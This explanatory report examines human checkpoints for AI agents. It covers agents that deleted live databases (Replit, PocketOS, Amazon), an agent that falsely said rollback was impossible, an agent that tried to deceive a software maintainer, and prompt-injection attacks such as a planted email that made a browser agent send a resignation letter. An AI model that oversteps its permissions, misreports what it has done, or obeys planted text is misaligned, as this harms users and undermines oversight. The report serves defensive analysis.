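Agents ask fewer questions when told that the user is busy. Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was waiting to answer questions or that the user was very busy. Across 300 attempts, it asked 266 questions when the user was waiting and 124 when the user was busy. Compared with asking no questions, its average score on the parts of each task rose by 25.6 points with the waiting user and 16.7 points with the busy one. The extra 142 questions therefore added about half as many points per question as the first 124.

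### When the answer comes late

An answer becomes less useful as the agent builds on its guess. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, express this as an upper bound:

V(t) ≤ V(0)·(1 − C(t))

In an experiment with more than 6,000 runs, agents received a missing detail at set points to measure how much value the answer lost with delay. On tool-use tasks with an unclear goal, agents that learned the goal a tenth of the way through solved 78% of tasks, almost as many as agents with full instructions (80%). Those that learned it halfway through solved 44%, and those that never learned it solved 40%. Information about which data to use stayed valuable until about halfway. On software repairs, supplying a missing rule near the end still raised success from 56% to 68%. Some of these groups were small, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

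An agent can't ask about everything at the start, because some gaps appear only once it looks around. When Claude Opus 4.6 could see only the description of a database task, it asked about 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% when it could explore the database. But an agent can explore before it builds anything. In the main Upwork experiment, agents could inspect the files and question the client, but had to finish asking before they wrote code. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 49% of projects this way and 26% when it could mix questions with coding. Li and colleagues suggest that agents that ask while coding may confuse old assumptions with current requirements. These results favor putting plan approval after the agent has explored and before it starts to build.

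Steering an agent while it works is harder. Raghavendra and colleagues simulated a demanding developer who inspected the agent's code and revealed requirements one at a time. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 27% of tasks this way, compared with 51% when it had all the requirements from the start. GPT-5.5 fell from 48% to 25%, and its cost per task rose from $2.78 to $9.84. About a third of the causes the researchers assigned to failures were requirements the agent had forgotten. A user who learns what they want from a first draft might therefore do better to write complete instructions and start a new run, though the experiment didn't test this.

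The simulated users in these experiments had the full requirements from the start, so the results measure how well agents collect what a user already knows. They don't measure how much real users learn from seeing a plan or a draft.

### Whether better models will need to ask less

Better models may infer what users want, remember their preferences, or build several versions and let the user choose. The evidence that models can infer what users want is fairly good. In Raghavendra and colleagues' experiment, the user gave only a vague description, but the first plans from some of the strongest models covered more than 80% of the goals in the full instructions. Coverage usually fell when agents wrote their first code, so the model that scored the plans may have scored them too high.

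*SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) recreated 109 tasks from recorded coding sessions and had a simulated user step in where the original user would have. The strongest of seven models, Claude Opus 4.8, needed an average of 1.38 corrections per session, and the weakest needed 2.17. Corrections include complaints and hints that something is wrong, but not new requests. The results show that users have less to correct when the agent is stronger, but they don't show whether users also have fewer requirements to supply.

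An agent that usually guesses correctly can still fail a task that depends on several guesses. If it guesses each of five independent preferences correctly 90% of the time, it gets all five right in 59% of tasks. To get all five right in 90% of tasks, it would need to guess each one correctly 98% of the time. GPT-6 Astra met 88.5% of the individual requirements in the Upwork tasks but completed only 67% of the projects.

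Memory should help with recurring preferences, such as a company's usual file format. None of these experiments gave agents a record of earlier work for the same user, so they don't show how much memory would help. A new project also raises choices the user has never made, and an old preference may no longer apply.

Building several versions is already cheap. Astra's model calls cost an average of $5.39 per Upwork task, although the tasks were simplified to run without the clients' accounts and systems. But the number of versions doubles with each open choice between two options, so five such choices give 32 versions, which would cost $172 to build. If the user spent ten minutes on each, comparing them would cost another $480 of the user's time. Answering five two-minute questions instead would cost $15 of that time.

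Showing users a few versions could still be better than asking them questions when they recognize what they want only once they see it, as with a page layout. The user then decides at output review instead of plan approval. This works less well for hidden behavior. Two versions of the shop's refund system would look identical until someone tried to refund a cancellation that no manager had approved. Extra versions also don't help if the user never told the agent what it may touch, because the agent can touch something it shouldn't while building any of them.

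## Deleted databases and other rare, costly agent errors

Coding agents have destroyed data that their users never asked them to touch. One deleted a live business database in July 2025 during a freeze on all changes, and another deleted a car-rental software company's records in April 2026. Both companies got their data back. Narrower permissions or a working undo function would have helped at least as much as requiring a person to approve dangerous actions, even though such cases look like the best argument for that requirement.

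### Replit, July 2025

Fortune (2025) reports that Replit's AI agent, which builds software from users' descriptions, deleted a live database during a "code and action freeze" that should have prevented any change. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was testing the agent on an app with records of more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

According to SaaStr's own account, the biggest problem was that the test and live versions of the app shared a database, which Lemkin's team hadn't realized. When some of the agent's queries came back empty, it ran destructive commands that affected live data. SaaStr had repeatedly told the agent not to change code, including eleven times in capital letters, but the software didn't enforce that instruction, and nobody had to approve the commands.

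The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. Replit's documentation already described a rollback that covered database changes, as The Stack points out. Lemkin tried a rollback anyway and recovered the data, according to the engineer Vanlightly. If Lemkin had left the recovery to the agent, the records might have stayed lost, so the most important human decision came after the error.

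Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion "should never be possible", in a post quoted by NDTV. He promised separate databases for development and live use, a mode in which the agent can only plan, and a refund. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reports that Replit soon released the separate databases in beta. In Replit's current documentation, the agent reads live data through a read-only copy. The main fix therefore removed the agent's ability to do this kind of damage without adding approvals for users.

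### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use for reservations and payments. On 24 April 2026, it was using the code editor Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6, the model whose time horizon METR had estimated at about 12 hours. The company's founder, Crane, recounts what happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

The agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It ran into a problem with its login details and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a storage disk, at the company's cloud host, Railway. It needed an access token to do this and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that token to manage web addresses, but it gave full control of the Railway account. The agent sent one request, which deleted the live database within nine seconds.

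Railway's API, which programs use to send Railway commands, carried out the deletion without asking for confirmation. PocketOS had written rules against destructive actions, and Cursor advertises guardrails against them, but neither stopped the request. Crane doesn't say whether Cursor was set to ask before running commands, so someone may have turned off a check that could have shown the request to a person.

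Crane published the agent's "confession", in which it listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. That explanation is plausible, but a model's account of its own behavior is weak evidence of what caused it.

The next morning, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars, and the rental companies had no record of them. PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy and spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the rest.

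Railway recovered all of the data, Abdelwahab reports for the company in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The company keeps separate disaster backups at another site. Abdelwahab also disputes Crane's claim that Railway offered no narrower tokens. They existed, but Railway's setup process didn't make it obvious which one to choose, and the easiest path gave the token more access than the work needed.

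Users already had 48 hours to undo deletions made through Railway's dashboard, but deletions through the API took effect at once. After the incident, Railway (2026) extended the 48 hours to the API, delayed the deletion of backups and promised to make the scope of each token clearer. The gap was publicly known. An employee told another customer in *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, that a deletion made through the API on 13 April was permanent, so not every customer could count on a recovery like PocketOS's.

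### Amazon's outages and the disputed sign-off rule

Amazon's cases are harder to establish because the company and the press disagree about the cause. In December 2025, one of its cloud services failed in one region. Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* summarizes press reports that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on, leading to a 13-hour outage. Kiro normally needs two people to sign off on its changes, but it had its operator's permissions, which were broader than expected.

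Amazon blames user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and argues that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. An unnamed senior employee, quoted by The Stack, said engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention". Both accounts involve excessive permissions. Amazon responded with several safeguards, including a new human check in the form of mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

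In March 2026, Amazon's shopping site went down for nearly six hours. A *Financial Times* report, *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, described a briefing note in which Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, said junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off on any AI-assisted change.

Amazon denies that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools. It says only one of the recent incidents involved such a tool, and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed wrong advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company told Fortune (2026) that junior and mid-level engineers don't need senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes. But *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites internal documents obtained by CNBC in which Treadwell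 promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the store. Amazon may have planned a rule that it never applied, or its denial and the documents may refer to different things.

Even if the rule existed, it might not have covered the wiki incident, because no AI had written the code and the engineer might not have counted the change as AI-assisted. A senior colleague could have caught the mistake if they knew that the wiki was out of date, but otherwise they would have found the advice just as convincing. Amazon says its systems let one team's error spread further than it should have. That calls for limits on what one change can affect, or for extra review of critical systems, whether a person or an AI wrote the change.

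### A maintainer refuses a harmful contribution

In July 2026, human review stopped an agent during cybersecurity tests run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The agents had open internet access, and the developers' misuse filters were off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) found that agents took unauthorized action against real people or organizations in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent proposed harmful code to a public software project and tried to deceive the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

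The maintainer was better placed to catch the attempt than someone clicking through permission prompts, because the code came from a stranger, the maintainer was responsible for the project, and the agent's task wasn't tied to the maintainer's deadline. Even so, AISI considers the safety margin narrow in several cases because it rested on "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". One refusal can't show how often maintainers would catch such an attempt.

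AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and admits it didn't revisit that decision quickly enough as models became more capable. It now requires a justification for internet access and is adding monitoring that can block actions during a test.

### Why fewer errors can leave total harm unchanged

If an agent takes N actions, each with a chance p of causing a severe error that costs L, the expected loss is

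N·p·L

Better agents have a lower p, but people also give them more work and wider access. In this example, the agent becomes ten times more reliable and its users give it ten times as much to do:

| | Actions per year | Chance of a severe error | Expected severe errors per year | Loss per error | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old agent | 100,000 | 1 in 1 million | 0.1 | $100,000 | $10,000 |
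| New agent, same access | 1 million | 1 in 10 million | 0.1 | $100,000 | $10,000 |
| New agent, wider access | 1 million | 1 in 10 million | 0.1 | $500,000 | $50,000 |

In all three rows, the company has about a 90% chance of going a year without a severe error. It is therefore very unlikely to learn from its own record that wider access has made the expected loss five times as large.

An average error rate can also hide the cost of rare errors. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 small mistakes in a year, at $20 each, and one deletion that costs $500,000. If developers eliminate nine-tenths of the small mistakes, the number of errors falls by about 90%, but the total loss falls by only about 3%, from $520,000 to $502,000. These figures understate the danger for a small firm, because one loss that would close the business is worse than many small losses with the same total.

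Severe errors may not become rarer at the same rate as ordinary ones. In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra, which is far more capable than its predecessors, carried out unauthorized attacks on software projects in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. This shows that a model can get better at its tasks without getting safer in this respect, though simulation results from one company's models don't establish a general trend.

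Deletions have continued with newer models. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and wiped it, according to a Russian security news site (Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*). In October, an agent reportedly deleted the finished season of a Swedish reality show (Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*). Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counted 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. These reports don't show whether the rate is rising or falling, because nobody knows how many actions agents took in the same period.

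### What would have stopped each incident

The table compares a human checkpoint with other protections. The last column is an untested inference from what an approver would probably have seen.

| Incident | Human gate at the time | Other protection that fits | Would a tired approver have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | None; the freeze was only an instruction | Separate test database; undo, which worked | Possibly, because any request during a freeze was suspicious |
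| PocketOS | None at Railway's API | Narrow token; delayed deletion | Probably not, because the request didn't show that the volume was live |
| Amazon, December 2025 | Two-person sign-off, reportedly bypassed | Narrow permissions | Possibly, if the request mentioned deletion |
| Amazon, wiki advice | An engineer, who followed the advice | Limits on how far one change can spread | Probably not, without knowing that the wiki was outdated |
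| UK test | Maintainer's review, which worked | Restricted internet access | Less likely than the alert maintainer |

The PocketOS incident best shows why approval alone can fail. An attentive reader would have known from the word "volumeDelete" that the request deleted something, but the request identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits. Someone who knew that the agent was working in staging could easily have assumed, as the agent apparently did, that the volume belonged there. Anthropic's testers approved most dangerous commands even when the danger was obvious.

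Crane wants destructive requests to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a code sent to a phone. Railway's systems record which service uses a volume, so it could have told an approver what the volume was for. A message that named the live database would have been much harder to approve by mistake than the raw command.

A gate also has to cover every route to the action. Railway's dashboard asked for confirmation before it deleted a project, but the agent used the API. At Amazon, the permissions of Kiro's operator reportedly let the agent skip the normal sign-off. Crane argues that the company that holds the data should enforce the limits, because instructions to a model are only advice. An approval prompt in the code editor wouldn't enforce them either if the agent could reach the database through another program.

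Narrow permissions don't depend on anyone's attention. If PocketOS's token had worked only for web addresses, the agent's mistaken plan would have ended in an error message. But the right permissions are hard to choose in advance. Tight limits block legitimate work, and people who keep running into them tend to create a broad token and leave it in a file. Stored credentials can also weaken separate test systems. PocketOS had a test system, but a credential on the same machine gave access to the live one.

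Some developers remove the dangerous command altogether. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) describes a new version of the database tool Prisma that no longer has a command to reset a database. This prevents an agent from wiping live data with a command meant for testing. But an agent with full rights to the database can still delete tables in other ways, and the PocketOS agent looked for a workaround when it lacked access.

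Delayed deletion and undo work even when everyone has misunderstood the request, provided someone notices in time. People notice a missing reservation database within minutes, but might not notice a missing archive of old contracts for months. Backups allow more time, but they can be old or incomplete. The backups in Antipov's report restored only part of the data, and PocketOS's customers had a day of chaos although Railway later recovered everything. None of these protections can take back a payment, a published secret or an email that someone has already read.

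### When a gate on irreversible actions earns its cost

Suppose an agent deletes live data 200 times a year, one deletion in 1,000 is a mistake, and a mistake costs $500,000. A careful approver spends a minute on each request, at $1.50, and stops 90% of the mistakes. A tired one spends ten seconds, at $0.25, and stops 13.6%, like Anthropic's testers. With a 48-hour delay, someone notices 95% of the mistakes in time and restores the data, after a disruption that costs $2,000. Leaving out false alarms and the cost of storage, the figures are:

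| Protection | Expected loss per year | Cost of review per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | $100,000 | $0 |
| Tired approver | $86,400 | $50 |
| Careful approver | $10,000 | $300 |
| Delayed deletion | $5,380 | $0 |
| Delayed deletion and careful approver | $538 | $300 |

Even the tired approver saves far more than the review costs, because the potential loss is so large. But a company relying on that person would still bear 86% of the loss. The delay alone does better than the careful approver, and adding that approver saves another $4,842 for $300.

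Making an action reversible can make the careful approver unnecessary much sooner than improving the agent's reliability alone. Without a delay, the break-even rate is one mistake in 300,000 deletions. If someone always noticed mistakes within the 48 hours, each would cost only $2,000, and the break-even rate would be one in 1,200. Review would then no longer be worthwhile for an agent that improved from one mistake in 1,000 to one in 10,000.

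The calculation also depends on the number of approval requests. At 200 a year, or about four a week, an approver can give each one a minute of attention. If the same person also has to approve thousands of harmless commands, their catch rate may drop toward the tired approver's. Anthropic found that only 0.8% of agent actions appeared irreversible, which suggests that requiring approval only for such actions could keep requests rare, at least for an agent that does ordinary work.

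Railway's own agent, which is separate from the one PocketOS used, holds destructive changes for the user to review, but this may not always be enough. In a Railway forum post, *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, johanstivenrengifo reported that the agent deleted a database disk after being asked to analyze a connection error. The report is unverified and leaves unclear whether the user approved the change.

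For deletions, the gate could also come after the delay instead of before it. The system would take the data offline at once and ask a person two days later whether to erase it for good. By then the approver could see whether anything had stopped working, which can't be determined from the original command. Payments and published messages don't allow this, so their gate has to come before the action and show the approver the amount, the recipient or the exact text.

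## Confirmation prompts as a defence against hijacked agents

Payments and sent messages are irreversible, so they attract people who want to misuse an agent. The PocketOS and Replit deletions were accidents, but in a prompt injection someone deliberately plants text to take control of the agent.

### An email that made an agent resign

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) gives an example. A user asked a browser agent to write an out-of-office reply. While doing this, the agent opened an email containing planted instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. It sent the letter and never wrote the reply. The attack did no harm because the email came from an automated attacker that OpenAI had built to find such weaknesses.

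A language model receives both the user's request and an email it reads as text, and nothing reliably separates commands from content. George Chalhoub of University College London told Fortune (2025) that prompt injection "collapses the boundary between the data and the instructions". OpenAI trains its models to tell the two apart, but says that prompt injection, like online scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

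### When agents ask for confirmation

OpenAI's early browser agent, Operator, asked for confirmation before critical actions, and its later browser, Atlas, asked before completing a purchase or sending an email. OpenAI has since retired Atlas but kept the practice of asking for confirmation. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), users get a default confirmation policy that instructs the model when it must pause for approval. OpenAI wrote a separate policy for dots, the always-on personal agents it launched in September 2026.

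The most detailed public rules are in OpenAI's *Computer use*, a guide for developers written for slightly older models:

| Action | Who decides, and when |
|---|---|
| Completing a password change, bypassing a browser's security warning | The user takes over |
| Paying, sending or posting a message, deleting data, changing who has access | The user confirms immediately before the action |
| Logging in to a site the user named, uploading a file, sharing specific private data | The user's original request is enough if it clearly allows the action |

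An agent should do as much safe work as it can before it asks the user for confirmation. Typing private data into a form counts as sharing it, since a web page can record text before anyone submits the form. Instructions in a web page or email never count as the user's permission.

Anthropic has moved from routine confirmation to auto mode, the automatic check described earlier. In Claude Code, a separate filter scans web pages and files for planted instructions and warns the agent about them. Anthropic designed the check never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, so users who want to send them have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

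OpenAI tested its confirmation policy in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complex permissions. The policy cut the share of runs with an unintended harmful outcome from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for the newer GPT-6 Astra. Astra's rate of data leaks was slightly higher with the policy (4.5%) than without it (4.3%). This is some of the clearest evidence that confirmation rules add less as agents improve, but the test mainly covered misjudgments in confusing situations, not attackers who adapt to the agent.

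### Why good ordinary work doesn't limit the risk

Let a be the share of tasks in which the agent meets an attack, s the chance that the attack succeeds, and e the agent's error rate on all other tasks. The chance that a task goes wrong is then

p = a·s + (1 − a)·e

Making an agent better at ordinary work lowers its ordinary error rate, e, but doesn't change the rate of successful attacks, a·s. Suppose an agent errs in 1 of 100,000 ordinary tasks, is attacked in 1 of 1,000, and 5.83% of attacks succeed. In 100,000 tasks, attacks cause about six bad outcomes and ordinary errors cause one. If attacks become ten times as common, they cause about 58 bad outcomes, even though the agent is as reliable as before.

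Attackers can also keep trying. If each attempt has the same independent chance of success, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − s)^k

In OpenAI's internal tests, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of injection attempts. At that rate, an attacker has an even chance of success after about 330 attempts, and 330 emails cost almost nothing to send. The security company Gray Swan tested Astra with a different set of 1,810 attacks, allowing up to 15 attempts per scenario. The estimated chance that at least one attempt succeeded was 8.5%, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Training against attacks clearly helped, but an 8.5% chance of success within 15 attempts is much less reassuring than the 99.79% figure.

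An average success rate also hides the most effective attack. If 99 attacks never work and one works 60% of the time, the average is 0.6%, but an attacker who finds the one that works will usually succeed and can then use it against many people. Willison similarly writes that in application security, "99% is a failing grade". Ordinary errors, by contrast, occur at roughly their average rate because nobody is searching for the inputs that cause them.

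This problem remains even after many attacks have failed. OpenAI tested dots against 16,600 malicious emails in 100 simulated runs, and none succeeded. If the emails' outcomes were independent, the 95% upper bound on the success rate would be about 0.02% per email. If the emails in a run tended to succeed or fail together, there would effectively be only 100 cases, and the bound would be about 3% per run. Human testers found weaknesses in how dots asked for confirmation and handled sensitive disclosures. OpenAI changed its policies in response and is still working on known vulnerabilities, which it describes as hard to exploit.

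### The Trajectory Labs evaluation

Anthropic's strongest evidence on prompt injection comes from Trajectory Labs, a company it commissioned to test Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex in July 2026. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios, kept them secret from Anthropic, and ran each ten times. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm in real use, such as financial fraud or a leak of sensitive data.

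| Agent | Attacks that succeeded without an automatic check | Attacks that succeeded with one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% (Full Access mode) | 5.83% (Auto-review mode) |

Each model faced 720 attempts in each mode, so the figures for GPT-5.6 Sol correspond to 137 and 42 successful attacks. If Anthropic averaged over the same three Claude models, the 0.09% corresponds to two successes in 2,160 attempts. A drop from two successes to none could easily be chance, so the evaluation is good evidence that these models resisted the attacks but weak evidence that the check helped. The results for Codex suggest more strongly that an automatic check can help, although its two modes may also differ in other restrictions.

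If the 720 attempts against each Claude model were independent, zero successes would put the 95% upper bound on the attack success rate at about 0.4%. But the test ran each of 72 scenarios ten times. If runs of the same scenario nearly always give the same result, there are effectively only 72 independent cases, and the bound rises to about 4%. Neither bound covers attacks unlike those in the test.

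Trajectory Labs had tuned the attacks on Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that was not among those tested. This could have put Claude at a disadvantage, if weaknesses carry over from one Claude model to the next, or at an advantage, if Anthropic had fixed Opus 4.7's weaknesses in later models. Either way, the test doesn't represent an attacker who practises on the exact product they want to attack. In August 2026, according to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, an outside researcher got past auto mode with Opus 5 in three or four of five runs, depending on the setup. Five runs are too few to establish a success rate, but they show that some attacks can work even though none succeeded in the earlier test.

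The comparison between the companies is also out of date. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results, and GPT-6 Astra has since replaced GPT-5.6 Sol as OpenAI's strongest model. Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection for both products, so it didn't test the safeguards in either company's browser extension.

In Anthropic's injection test, no group of runs had a person approving actions, which is the most important gap for human checkpoints. Anthropic wrote that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review "on every measure we tested", but this test compared auto mode with agents that had no check at all. The experiment with 1,053 testers did include people, but it used obviously dangerous commands, not actions proposed by a hijacked agent. Neither study measures how often a person would stop a prompt injection.

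### What a person adds

A person can stop an injection that has already fooled the model. Any user who had asked for an out-of-office reply and then read a request to send their chief executive a resignation letter would have refused it. A refusal can also end the attack, since the user now knows something is wrong and can stop the agent before the next attempt.

A confirmation prompt is an independent protection only if the agent doesn't control whether it appears. OpenAI's confirmation policy is a set of instructions to the model, and a hijacked model may ignore them too. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) calls instructions alone "a weak defense" and recommends approval controls that stay effective when the agent is mistaken or manipulated. ChatGPT has some controls of this kind, such as a setting, offered to some users, that requires approval before ChatGPT reads information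 or makes changes in connected apps. According to xAI's *Use Grok Bot*, the company's personal agent, Grok Bot, uses a separate automatic review to decide when to ask.

The person also has to see what the agent is about to do. If the prompt contains only the agent's description of the action, a hijacked agent can present a harmful action as the one the user requested. Anthropic's automatic check ignores the agent's explanations for the same reason. When Anthropic included them along with the agent's tool results, the check got worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. The check used a model as the reviewer and the agents weren't hijacked, but a person who reads an agent's explanation could be misled in the same way.

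xAI's approval card shows the proposed operation and its inputs, and OpenAI advises companies to show reviewers the effect of an action, what it changes and where any data will go. Such details are useful only if the person can check them. A payment can have the right amount and the wrong recipient, and an account number doesn't reveal the error unless the approver compares it with a trusted record. Approval fatigue makes that comparison less likely.

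Even so, a prompt before a large payment is cheap compared with what it protects. Take a ten-second confirmation that costs $0.25, a $10,000 payment, and a person who stops half of the fraudulent payments. Leaving out false alarms and ordinary errors, the prompt is worthwhile when attackers target more than this share of payments:

| Chance that an attack gets past the agent and its automatic check | Break-even share of payments attacked |
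|---|---|
| 0.09% | 1 in 18 |
| 5.83% | 1 in 1,200 |
| 60% | 1 in 12,000 |

A confirmation prompt is less valuable when the agent is more resistant to attack, so human approval isn't essential for every agent. But it is hard to know how resistant an agent is. A company may measure an attack success rate of 0.09% with old attacks and face 60% when someone finds a new one. This is a good reason to keep the prompt on large payments for longer than the average test result would justify.

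A confirmation prompt at the last step can't undo everything the agent did earlier. In OpenAI's example, an agent reads confidential customer records and drafts a reply. A person can stop the reply, but the agent has already read the records and may be able to disclose them through another route that needs no approval.

### Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

The other approach is to assume that some attacks will succeed and limit the damage. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) lists three properties that are dangerous in combination:

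- The agent processes untrusted input, such as web pages or email from strangers.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, Meta wants an agent to have at most two of these properties in a session. The agent that sent the resignation letter had all three. To stay within that limit, it could have read only messages from trusted senders, worked without access to the user's real accounts, or written a draft and left the sending to the user. In the last case, the planted instructions might still have fooled it, but they would have produced an unwanted draft instead of a resignation.

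The rule mainly reduces L, the loss from a successful attack, rather than s, the chance that one succeeds, so it can protect against attacks that nobody has tested. It also works without a human deciding on every action. A research agent can browse freely in an isolated browser that holds none of the user's logins or private files. Meta allows an agent to change its combination during a session, for example by searching the web first and then losing its ability to communicate before it opens private data.

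But the separation must hold in practice. A trusted sender may unknowingly forward planted text, and a browser stops being isolated once someone logs in to their email in it. Meta also warns that the rule doesn't stop an agent from making ordinary mistakes or false statements in its answers, and that users may confirm an action without reading the warning.

The rule is hardest to apply to the most useful assistants. An agent that answers email, arranges meetings and buys tickets needs all three properties for much of its work. Meta then requires supervision, through human approval or "another reliable means of validation". It currently prefers conventional software limits and human approval, but is studying whether other AI systems could supervise agents that work in the background, since people are poorly suited to doing so. An automatic check that nobody could get past would satisfy the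 rule, but the August attack on auto mode suggests that at least one widely used check can still be bypassed.

Companies can still reduce the number of decisions people have to make. In another of OpenAI's examples, a code repository contains instructions for a coding agent to install an unapproved package and disable a security test. The repository's rules block the unsafe changes, and the agent can propose code but not merge it. A person can then review the final proposal instead of approving every command.

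### Where a person is still needed

Software can handle many payments and messages without a person, for example by enforcing a spending limit, allowing payments only to known accounts, or restricting email to colleagues. OpenAI describes an invoice agent that may pay routine bills but needs approval to renew a subscription, because a renewal creates a new legal commitment even when the supplier and the amount are allowed.

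A person's approval is most useful when an agent that has read untrusted material wants to do something irreversible outside those limits, such as paying a new recipient, sending private information to a stranger, or giving someone access to an account. These requests should be rare enough for the person to read each one properly. The system that carries out the action should generate the prompt and show the real recipient and content. For a large payment to a new account, the approver should also confirm the details through a channel the agent can't alter, such as a phone number already on file.

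With private data, the user has to decide earlier. If they wouldn't want a website to have a document, the safest time to refuse is before the agent can open it. The latest they can usefully refuse is before the agent types any of it into a page.
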